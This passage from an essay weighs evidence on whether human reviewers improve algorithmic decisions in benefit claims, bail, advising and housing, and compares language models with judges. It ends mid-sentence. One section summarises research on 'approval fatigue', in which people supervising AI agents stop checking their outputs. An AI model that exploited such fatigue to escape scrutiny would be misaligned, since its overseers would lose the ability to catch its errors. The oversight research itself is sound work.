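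Part of the failure may lie in enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022) traces the right through a 1995 EU directive to a French law of the late 1970s, and reports that authorities scarcely enforced it before the GDPR. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right", but they still see human intervention as a useful safeguard against organisations that abdicate responsibility for their systems. If authorities hardly ever enforced a right, its record is weak evidence of what a capable reviewer could do for people under a stronger version.

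Adams-Prassl's alternative also keeps human judgement. If the claimant contests the refusal, whoever hears the challenge must decide whether caring for a dying parent was a good cause. A critic who wants software to hear the challenge too would need a different argument, about what software can do.

### Nine jobs for a person

Lawmakers may want a person involved for reasons that have little to do with better decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles a human can play in an algorithmic decision, often several at once. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which role they want the human to play, so nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. One might use the late claim to sort the roles by the abilities each requires, which the paper doesn't do.

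| Role | Purpose | What the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the result to the case or counter bias | Judgement, especially to fit the result to the case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Training on the system |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | Judgement, if the reasons must be the decider's own |
| Dignitary | Protect the claimant's dignity | A person, and for Susienka one who feels the weight of the decision |
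| Accountability | Take liability or blame | Only a person |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has acted, or represent other people and their values | Often only a person |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Perhaps nobody, since a compulsory delay would do |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Only a person |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Patience and clear explanation |

An agency could fill several of these roles with almost anyone. If a legislator wants someone who can be sued, the reviewer's understanding of grief is irrelevant. A professional association that wants to protect its members' jobs has a motive to praise human judgement whether or not that judgement is good. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that people sometimes invoke discretion to cover purposes that would sound worse if stated openly.

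But counting the roles on each side proves little, because people don't care about them equally. People who want somebody to read the letter mostly have in mind what Crootof and colleagues call situational correction. In their example, a medical system calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should question the result. The doctor is partly supplying information that the system lacks, like the letter in the late claim, but also needs judgement to see that this information undermines the calculation and to choose what to do instead.

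Crootof and colleagues warn that this kind of correction can go too far. Every case is different in some way, and a reviewer who departs from the general answer for every difference gives up the consistency that justified the software. The three take no position on whether humans or machines should decide, and say they generally can't agree about it.

They do agree that lawmakers fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who hears that software is bad at context adds a human, who is good at it, and expects the strengths of both. In practice the software changes the human's work, sometimes into tasks that people do badly, such as staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong.

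One example is the American destroyer USS *John McCain*. In 2017 its captain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer control of the steering by accident. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one had control. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

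Defenders of human reviewers say some arguments against them mistake the effects of poor working conditions for a lack of ability, as if the collision showed that sailors can't steer. If a reviewer has two minutes per claim and a screen that hides the letter, her failures show very little about whether she could recognise a good cause. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports this defence with a taxonomy of failures in such arrangements, many of which are outside the human's control. It also faults British and EU law for focusing on arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want, and warns against scapegoating the people involved.

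If defenders of human review blame every failure on working conditions, no evidence could count against the reviewer. They need to specify what good conditions would be and accept the results of testing people under them. Crootof and colleagues point to the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where some regulators consider the equipment, the operators and the organisation together. A benefit agency could do the same by testing whether reviewers notice relevant facts on the screen they use at work.

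### Cover for flawed software

Green thinks requiring human oversight can do harm even when the overseers try their best. He concludes from studies of overrides and automation bias that people can't reliably provide the protection lawmakers expect. If so, the requirement makes flawed software look safe enough to adopt.

He surveyed 41 policy documents. Ten of them concern controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child protection, and all ten emphasise human discretion. The developer of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, admits that the algorithm can make mistakes and recommends encouraging staff to override it where appropriate. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics complained, it described the same algorithm as a "second opinion". Agencies and vendors can thus take credit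 when the software works and blame its users when it fails.

After Detroit police arrested a Black man on the basis of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed his officers' "sloppy" investigative work. He denied that facial recognition had failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

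Courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

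He would instead make agencies justify the software before they use it. He would forbid some uses outright, because they would be unjust even with perfect oversight. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it planned to combine the algorithm with human judgement, it would first test whether the combination improved decisions, in experiments with members of the public and then with officials. After adoption it would keep checking, for example by looking for racial disparities in overrides.

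The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a report and a public meeting.

Green's proposal would have exposed many bad systems earlier, but it gives limited support to the view that humans add nothing. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, he recommends relying solely on people if the algorithm is untrustworthy, and mainly on people even if it is trustworthy. His reason is that algorithms only follow predetermined rules, an argument that is weaker for a language model. Still, the recommendation shows that he is criticizing human oversight of software, and that he trusts human discretion enough to reserve decisions for it.

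He also observes that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. A reviewer who is bad at spotting wrong refusals might therefore do well if she read the letter first and decided without seeing the software's answer.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call the use of a human as advertising "humanwashing" and compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they protect the environment. They first object to the word "loop", which made sense in the control of robots. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the sensors register what the motors did. A person who supervises this cycle really is in a loop.

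When an agency refuses a late claim, it tells the claimant but normally sends nothing back to the software. Calling the reviewer a "human in the loop" therefore hides important facts, such as what she sees, when she can act and whether her action changes anything. Wilson and colleagues recognise a real loop in some systems that learn from people's feedback, but that learning isn't designed to protect the person whose claim is being decided.

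The paper suggests asking what effect the human is supposed to have on the decision and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the claim of human involvement is probably humanwashing, on the paper's account. Agencies can usefully ask vendors this, but they should be careful with the answer, because a reviewer may leave nearly every result alone when the software is nearly always right. She may also improve how claimants experience the process without changing the result, which would matter to anyone who values a hearing for its own sake. The paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. Planned surveys and observation of people at work are meant to find out what those "in the loop" do.

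### Discretion on the designers' desks

These critics all focus on the person near the end of the process, but the important choices may have been made by then. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described how computers had changed decisions about student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials once decided cases from paper files ("street-level bureaucracy"). Later, screens guided them through each case ("screen-level bureaucracy"), and eventually software handled ordinary cases from start to finish ("system-level bureaucracy"). In a system-level bureaucracy, the people who turn statutes into decision trees and code hold much of the discretion that caseworkers used to have.

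Sceptics reply to the fear that automation removes the human element by pointing out that the designers who decide what counts as "good cause" are people too. These designers have time to consult a lawyer and compare examples, unlike an official who must close forty files by evening. On this view, a law that requires a human reviewer at the end of the process keeps a person involved at the stage where the least is left to decide.

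Defenders can reply that some discretion is hard to move from officials to system designers. Koivisto, although sceptical of human superiority, notes that legislators sometimes leave a provision vague on purpose so that front-line officials can use their discretion. Designers who replace such a provision with a list turn a judgement about one person into a rule about a class of people. They may lack the authority to do that, since a statute that gives officials the power to decide doesn't necessarily let a software contractor decide for them in advance.

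The move also means that a mistake can harm more people. A designer who doesn't think of home care as a good reason wrongs every carer who uses the form, not just those whose letters would have reached one reviewer. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to defend the software in public before switching it on, and a carers' organisation could point out that the list of accepted reasons omits care at home. A claimant whose reason nobody had anticipated would still need someone with the power to depart from the list.

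## Whether human discretion improves decisions

A reviewer who can go beyond a list of accepted reasons can help a claimant whose circumstances the designers overlooked, but she can also overturn a correct decision. An agency therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are right when they disagree with the software.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on benefit claims and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and overrides 100. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If 40 overrides correct errors and 60 create them, the number of errors rises to 80 − 40 + 60 = 100. If 60 correct errors and 40 create them, it falls to 60.

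More generally, if the software makes *E* errors and *r* of the reviewer's *n* overrides are right, the number of errors afterwards is

*E − r + (n − r) = E + n − 2r*.

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

It is hard for a reviewer to improve on software that is usually right. Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 100 decisions at random will correct about 8 errors and introduce about 92, leaving about 164. If she overrides more than 160 decisions, she will add more errors than she removes, even if she catches all 80. If she ignores the software and decides every claim herself with 90% accuracy, she will make 100 errors. A reviewer who judges claims well can therefore still do harm if she doesn't know when to disagree with the software.

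These sums assume that each decision has a known right answer and that all errors are equally harmful. The second assumption is easy to relax. If wrongly refusing a carer does three times as much harm as wrongly paying a claim, changing refusals into acceptances does more good than harm as long as more than a quarter of the changes are right. But the sums can't be done without the first assumption, because errors can't be counted if nobody can say which decisions were wrong.

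### Bail judges against a scoring system

Meehl's broken-leg case is easy to get right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how people do in harder cases. It studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The law requires these judges to release most defendants while keeping down "misconduct", meaning missed court dates and new arrests. They may not pursue any other aim, so it is unusually clear what counts as a mistake.

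The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, software added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall, but 54 per cent of those to detain and only 12 per cent of those to release.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who take more risks. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the city had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge does better or worse than the algorithm in this comparison only if she disagrees with it about which people are risky, not just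 about how many to release.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

This comparison is limited by what researchers call the selective-labels problem. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns what he would have done if a judge had released him. Suppose a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 80, including 10 whom the judge jailed. The court records can't show how those 10 would have behaved.

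Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released does not help much in comparing judges with the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues assumed that all of these defendants would have behaved well, and then that all would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

To narrow this down, they used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random among people arrested at the same time and place. All the judges therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others. The more people a judge released, the fewer outcomes were missing. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7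 per cent if the city had jailed nobody. They did the same for the people below each risk score, which showed how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Among those released, the rate was 15.9 per cent, higher than the 14.7 per cent estimated for releasing everyone, because the judges jailed many people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

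The 69 per cent figure is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90 per cent figure is firmer and stayed at 87 per cent or above when the researchers relied less on extending the line. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90 per cent in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where the police look, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

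### What the better judges used

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, which suggests that luck doesn't fully explain this small group's success. The researchers couldn't reliably identify individual good judges, so they compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others, whom they called high-skill. The high-skill group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

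The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the software equally often and used the facts in its calculation in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The low-skill judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. In a survey, they also attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and money. The high-skill judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 9.9 points less likely to set money bail.

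The low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The rate for high-skill judges hardly changed.

Years of experience made no measurable difference, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that practice without clear feedback does not build reliable intuition. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The researchers suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives.

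The judges in the study usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video link for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The findings therefore show how people use extra entries on a form when they are in a hurry, which is a narrower conclusion than "humans are worse than algorithms". They can't show what the same judges would have done after half an hour with the defendant, and they are even weaker evidence about a reviewer who reads a letter and telephones the claimant.

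Earlier research on overrides had been mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. In a 2021 study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. In another study, an algorithm's predictions helped radiologists on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's circumstances.

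### Advisers who knew the students

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of 1,037 students who entered Georgia State University in 2016. About half received ordinary advice. The others joined an intensive programme in which software warned advisers about students at academic risk, and specially trained advisers met the students regularly and reviewed their degree plans. Students in the programme had better grades and more credits after four years, and more of them had graduated after six.

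The trial shows that the programme worked at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions that tried it found significant benefits. It's unclear from the trial how much of the improvement came from the advisers' judgement, since the students also got the warning software and more attention.

Schechtman and colleagues looked for the advisers' judgement in the logs of 3,507 meetings, where advisers had recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave. They paired students with almost identical university records, including similar school grades and family finances. Then they randomly swapped the recorded help between the students in each pair and checked whether it now predicted the students' results less well. If it did, either the help had affected the results or the advisers had known something that was not in the records.

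Five of the 20 kinds of help passed this test. Students whose advisers worked on a degree plan with them tended to get high grades, and students whose advisers recommended a schedule tended to stay enrolled. The other three kinds, which were correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress and arranging another appointment, were associated with lower grades. This doesn't necessarily mean they did harm, because a good adviser will spend more time on students in trouble. Likewise, students who asked for a schedule may already have been planning to come back.

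Schechtman and colleagues prove mathematically that records of this kind cannot show which explanation is right. They estimate that 67 per cent of the advisers' interventions were "potentially" expert choices based on information the software lacked. The estimate is generous because, when a type of help passed the test overall, every use of it was counted. The advisers' written notes are more convincing. One example, based on a real case, describes help that no warning system based on grades would have suggested. A student said that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, so the adviser put together a schedule with classrooms close to each other.

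However, the software flagged students who might need help, and the advisers decided what help to give. They were not overriding the software. An adviser can be very good at choosing help without being good at spotting when the software has flagged the wrong student.

### Placing homeless households

Caseworkers in St. Louis placed homeless households without an algorithm between 2007 and 2014. To find a simple rule the caseworkers seemed to follow, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, later trained a decision tree to predict each placement using a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, income and calls to a hotline. The tree matched 9,481 of 12,546 placements, and the researchers treated the other 3,065 as discretion.

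They then concentrated on two options. Transitional housing offers more support than an emergency shelter and generally does more to prevent people from becoming homeless again, but places are scarce. Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households for whom the rule predicted a shelter, and sent 749 to a shelter for whom it predicted transitional housing. A statistical model estimated how much each household would benefit from transitional housing:

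*benefit = P(return to homelessness | shelter) − P(return to homelessness | transitional housing)*.

The 688 households stood to benefit more than random groups of the same size for whom the rule also predicted a shelter, which is evidence of good judgement. The 749 households stood to benefit about as much from the housing they missed as random groups did. Pokharel and colleagues see this as a success because the caseworkers saved scarce places without unusual losses. But ideally the caseworkers would have picked households that needed the housing less, and by this measure they chose no better than chance.

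The rule was also an easy benchmark to beat, since it used at most four questions about each household. A more complex model predicted the caseworkers' placements much better from the same records, which suggests that many of the "discretionary" choices followed a regular pattern. The researchers find this consistency reassuring, but it could include unfair patterns, since the rule for transitional housing generally favoured households headed by men. Because the estimates of benefit came from recorded facts, software might have identified the same 688 households. The study gives good evidence that caseworkers improved on a crude rule, but it doesn't show that they knew anything missing from the records.

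### When exceptions run short

A caseworker who gives someone a scarce place today can't give it to someone else tomorrow. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with an official who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a series of decisions. In the model, she should use one now only if it does at least as much good as she could expect from saving it.

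Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two cases to decide. There is a 50% chance that the second case will need an override, which would then do 10 units of good on average. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 units, so she should use it on the first case only if it would do at least 5 units of good there. She may as well use overrides early if they all do about the same amount of good, but she should be patient if most do a little good and a few prevent a disaster.

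Pokharel and colleagues then looked at when caseworkers in St. Louis had departed from the simple rule. For each extra household that had left transitional housing in the past week, the odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter when the rule predicted transitional housing fell by about 5 per cent. The odds of any departure from the rule were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than between Tuesday and Friday, and they were also lower at weekends.

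Caseworkers may have been rationing their overrides, but staffing or harder cases held over the weekend could also explain the weekly pattern. The data don't show whether the overrides helped anyone. Still, a benefit office could easily ration exceptions by accident. If managers question any reviewer who accepts more than ten late claims a month, a carer whose letter arrives on the 28th may have a worse chance than one whose letter arrives on the 2nd.

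In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova argued for keeping humans involved, based on decisions in which child-welfare workers corrected faulty risk scores. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues described how workers reduced racial disparities in algorithmic decisions. A smaller disparity doesn't prove that each decision was right, but it matters if the scores treated some families unfairly. The 2023 paper by Pokharel and colleagues also summarises interviews by Kawakami and others with workers who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. These workers used what they knew about a family to make up for the tool's limits, but pressure from their organisation sometimes led them to follow the tool's score against their better judgement.

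### Reasons for agreeing with the software

Bail judges can feel a similar pressure. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation from an algorithm with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same, so they can't have been responding to new information about the defendant.

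Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the official advice. This is close to the reverse of Elish's "moral crumple zone", because some of the blame shifts from the human to the software.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. These judges may have read every file carefully and then chosen what was safest for their careers. Training them to be more sceptical of software would not remove that motive.

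Automation bias is a different problem, in which people accept the software's answer without checking it properly. People with this bias can still override the software. The bail judges in the larger study seem to have relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others. Their release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, but they also made many bad overrides. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, which Schechtman and colleagues discuss, people followed risk scores selectively, often in a way that increased existing bias. General advice to trust the software more, or less, won't help people who distrust it in the wrong cases.

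Showing people an algorithm's output does not reliably improve their decisions either. *Your Honor* (Conzo, 2026) describes research on American judges by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which found that algorithms do not always make decisions more objective and consistent.

### Approving what an AI agent has done

The newest systems, AI agents, are harder to check because they use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. In a benefit office, an agent might read the letter about the dying parent, search the claimant's earlier files, look up the guidance on good cause and draft a refusal, then send it to a reviewer for approval. To check the refusal properly, the reviewer would need to know whether the agent had found the right files and interpreted them correctly, as well as whether its conclusion was sensible.

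Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents for long periods damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents produce text faster than people can read it and keep asking for permission to continue. Users start to approve these requests without paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Users also take shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is well written or cites sources. Even experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

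If the agent does the work every day, people get less practice doing it themselves. A reviewer who has spent two years approving drafts may struggle to judge a difficult letter on her own, and a new reviewer may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train the next system on data that includes careless approvals.

They recommend adding pauses at important points and designing screens that help people regain an overview. They also recommend that organisations rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps their skills up. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, which is another reason for reviewers to read the letter first.

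The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from programmers and people who use chatbots, and some of it is preliminary. It gives strong reasons to expect that benefit reviewers would miss errors, but it doesn't estimate how many.

In the example of the 1,000 claims, a reviewer who approves everything leaves all 80 errors in place. A good reviewer would do better, but one who makes 100 overrides and gets 60 of them wrong would do worse. Most of the bail judges would have done better by following the risk scores, on the measure that Angelova and colleagues used. An agency that sets a target for overrides to end rubber-stamping could therefore easily increase its mistakes.

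### Information, goals and time

| Study | What people had that the software or rule did not use | Goal measured | Time with the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Other entries in a written report | Few missed court dates and new arrests | Under five minutes, usually after deciding | 90% of judges worse than the algorithm, 10% better |
| Schechtman and colleagues, college advice | Conversations with students | High grades and staying enrolled | Repeated meetings over four years | Signs that advisers used extra information well |
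| Pokharel and colleagues, homelessness | Whatever the caseworkers learned about the household | Not becoming homeless again | Not measured | Better than a short rule in one direction |

In the table, people seem to do well when they have time and know things the software doesn't. This is plausible and fits the finding that radiologists benefited from an algorithm only when they also had contextual information. But the people with more information also faced easier tests. Only the judges had to beat a working algorithm. The caseworkers had to beat a four-question rule, and the advisers only had to do something that the university's records couldn't explain.

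The judges all received the same kind of report, so information also can't explain why some did so much better than others. The better judges were apparently good at ignoring irrelevant details. If the benefit office gives every reviewer the full letter, some will notice who was caring for the parent at night, but others will be put off by the spelling.

The effect of time is even less certain, because none of these studies gave similar people different amounts of time for the same decisions. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving some reviewers two minutes per claim and others twenty.

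Whether a human decision counts as a success depends on the goal. The caseworkers in St. Louis departed from the rule mostly for households that were less vulnerable than average. Moving such a household into transitional housing may be wise if the aim is to keep as many people as possible from becoming homeless again, but a mistake if the policy is to help the most vulnerable people first, however much the household benefits. Similarly, a student who leaves Georgia State counts against the adviser in the enrolment figures, but may have moved to a more suitable university.

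Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every place, because the results depend on who the humans are. They suggest learning from the best judges and restricting the worst, but an agency may not know which are which. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers found most of the individual estimates too imprecise to use. A small benefit office would probably have to improve its reviewers' information and working conditions without knowing who its best reviewers were.

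### Decisions without an answer key

All of these measurements depend on a goal that someone has already chosen. Angelova and colleagues say their method would be hard to use for sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once, and that college admissions pose similar difficulties. The late claim is even harder to assess because there is no later outcome to check.

The agency could ask three experienced officials to decide the same 1,000 claims and treat the majority's answer as correct. If they split two to one on 70 claims, a reviewer who sided with the minority each time would appear to make 70 errors, even though an experienced official agreed with her on every one. Most of the 80 errors in the original example could be disagreements of this kind. The agency could still check whether reviewers noticed the important parts of each letter and whether their reasons made sense, but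 it would no longer be measuring accuracy.

Accuracy studies also don't measure what a hearing means to the person who has one. If the city abolished its five-minute bail hearings, the misconduct rate might hardly change, since the judges had usually decided beforehand. But defendants would lose their only chance to speak to the person who decided whether they went home. They may value that chance even when it comes too late to affect the decision, as the students in Lind's experiment did. They might also reasonably ask for a hearing before the judge decides.

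## Whether machines can exercise discretion

Like reviewers, software that decides late claims is hard to test because there is no agreed list of right answers. Researchers have nevertheless given language models cases that human judges had already decided and compared the models' decisions with the judges'. They have learned a fair amount about how models apply rules and standards, but much less about how models treat people.

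### Moor's case for testing

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the American philosopher James Moor argued that how well a computer can do an intellectual task is an empirical question. He thought that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people, so neither enthusiasts nor critics were entitled to be sure.

Moor thought the right kind of evidence depends on the decision. A bet on a horse race has a clear standard, because the horse either wins or doesn't. If a computer keeps picking winners, its reasons hardly matter. A professor's grades have a fuzzy standard. Nobody can count how many are correct, but a colleague can check the reasons for each one. "Good cause" is a fuzzy standard too, so Moor's approach would be to read the reasons the software gives for accepting or refusing a claim.

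His example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted its recommendations in 75 per cent of cases but disagreed with each other about some of them.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected that computers will always be outsiders to human affairs, so they would judge people on grounds that nobody should accept. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat patients better than anyone in the patients' own community, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at choosing a drug to treat one.

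The reply is strong, but Moor's method works less well for language models than it did for MYCIN. MYCIN's explanation listed rules it had applied. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. A tribunal could still check whether the stated reasons justify refusing the claim, but it would learn less about how the model will decide the next claim.

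### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) took an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and repeated it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers used four versions of the case, varying whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

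Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in a similar way, while the professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried different prompts but could not make the model decide more like the judges. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who follows the law regardless of anything else in the case.

This result can count for or against the model. A defendant shouldn't fare worse because he is hard to like, so ignoring the portrait and following precedent is a skill that the judges lacked. But a judge sometimes needs to see that following precedent would be unjust, and a decision-maker who never departs from it is not exercising discretion. The experiment shows what influenced each group, but not what should have influenced them. A Washington Post commentary, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research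 From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing.

In the late claim, caring for a dying parent is legally relevant, because the reviewer can consider it when deciding whether there was "good cause". But the decision shouldn't depend on how much sympathy the claimant's writing evokes, so two moving pages should count no more than one flat line. If GPT-4o's behaviour carried over to benefit claims, it might treat the man who wrote one line more fairly than a reviewer who had recently lost her mother would.

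*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran's summary of their study, concludes that human judging has a value that AI by its nature cannot replicate. The study can't establish what AI is like by nature, because it covered only one model's decisions in one case. Their next study used newer models and a different task.

This time the comparison was with 61 federal judges, who had decided which state's law should govern an invented car accident. In the versions set in Wyoming, a rule told them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the South Dakota versions, a standard told them to look for the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each decider reached the legally correct result:

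| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The models vary widely, so not all language models strictly obey the law. The judges' 52 per cent is also hard to explain as mercy. According to the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, making one party more sympathetic had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. Posner and Saran suggest that judges may use the latitude in a standard to avoid a bad result. But the judges also made mistakes under the Wyoming rule, which left them little latitude, and their results under the rule and the standard did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

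GPT-5's perfect score also depends partly on the answer key. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the original experiment, assumed that South Dakota's standard required the law of the state where both parties lived. If a competent judge could weigh the connections differently, half the test measured agreement with their view. They also acknowledged that the rule and the standard led to different states' laws, so a judge who preferred one state's law would have seemed to respond to the form of the instruction.

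Posner returned to these results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He attributed the models' rigidity to learning from the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions as if the law alone had decided the case, even when something else influenced them, and a model trained on the opinions has no access to those other influences. This is plausible, but it also means that judges have left some of their real reasons out of the opinions, which are supposed to let other people check their reasoning.

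### Between the rule and the circumstances

A decider with practical wisdom would weigh both the time limit and the claimant's situation. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested this balance directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short written cases and covered about 50,000 decisions.

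People gave some weight to both legal rules and justice, while the models tended to consider only one of them. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir instructed them to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when instructed to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers drew attention to sympathy for a party or asked what a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

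A benefit agency that used one of these models might therefore decide most late claims when it wrote the prompt. The scheme requires the agency to decide whether each claimant's reason excuses the delay, but a prompt that said "apply the 14-day limit" could lead the model to refuse most claims, and one that said "do what is fair" could lead it to accept them. The person who wrote the prompt would have exercised most of the discretion, perhaps without noticing.

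All three models were old by October 2026. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from that month, tests newer ones on 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and text. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gives the court's actual decision, one applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one argues from the story without proper legal support. The researchers then checked which judgment each model's result was closest to.

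They borrow the design from Dworkin's picture of discretion as a space inside a belt of restriction. A decider can go wrong by leaving the belt or by standing still inside it, and a single score for accuracy would hide the difference. On the 128 cases used for evaluation, the results were:

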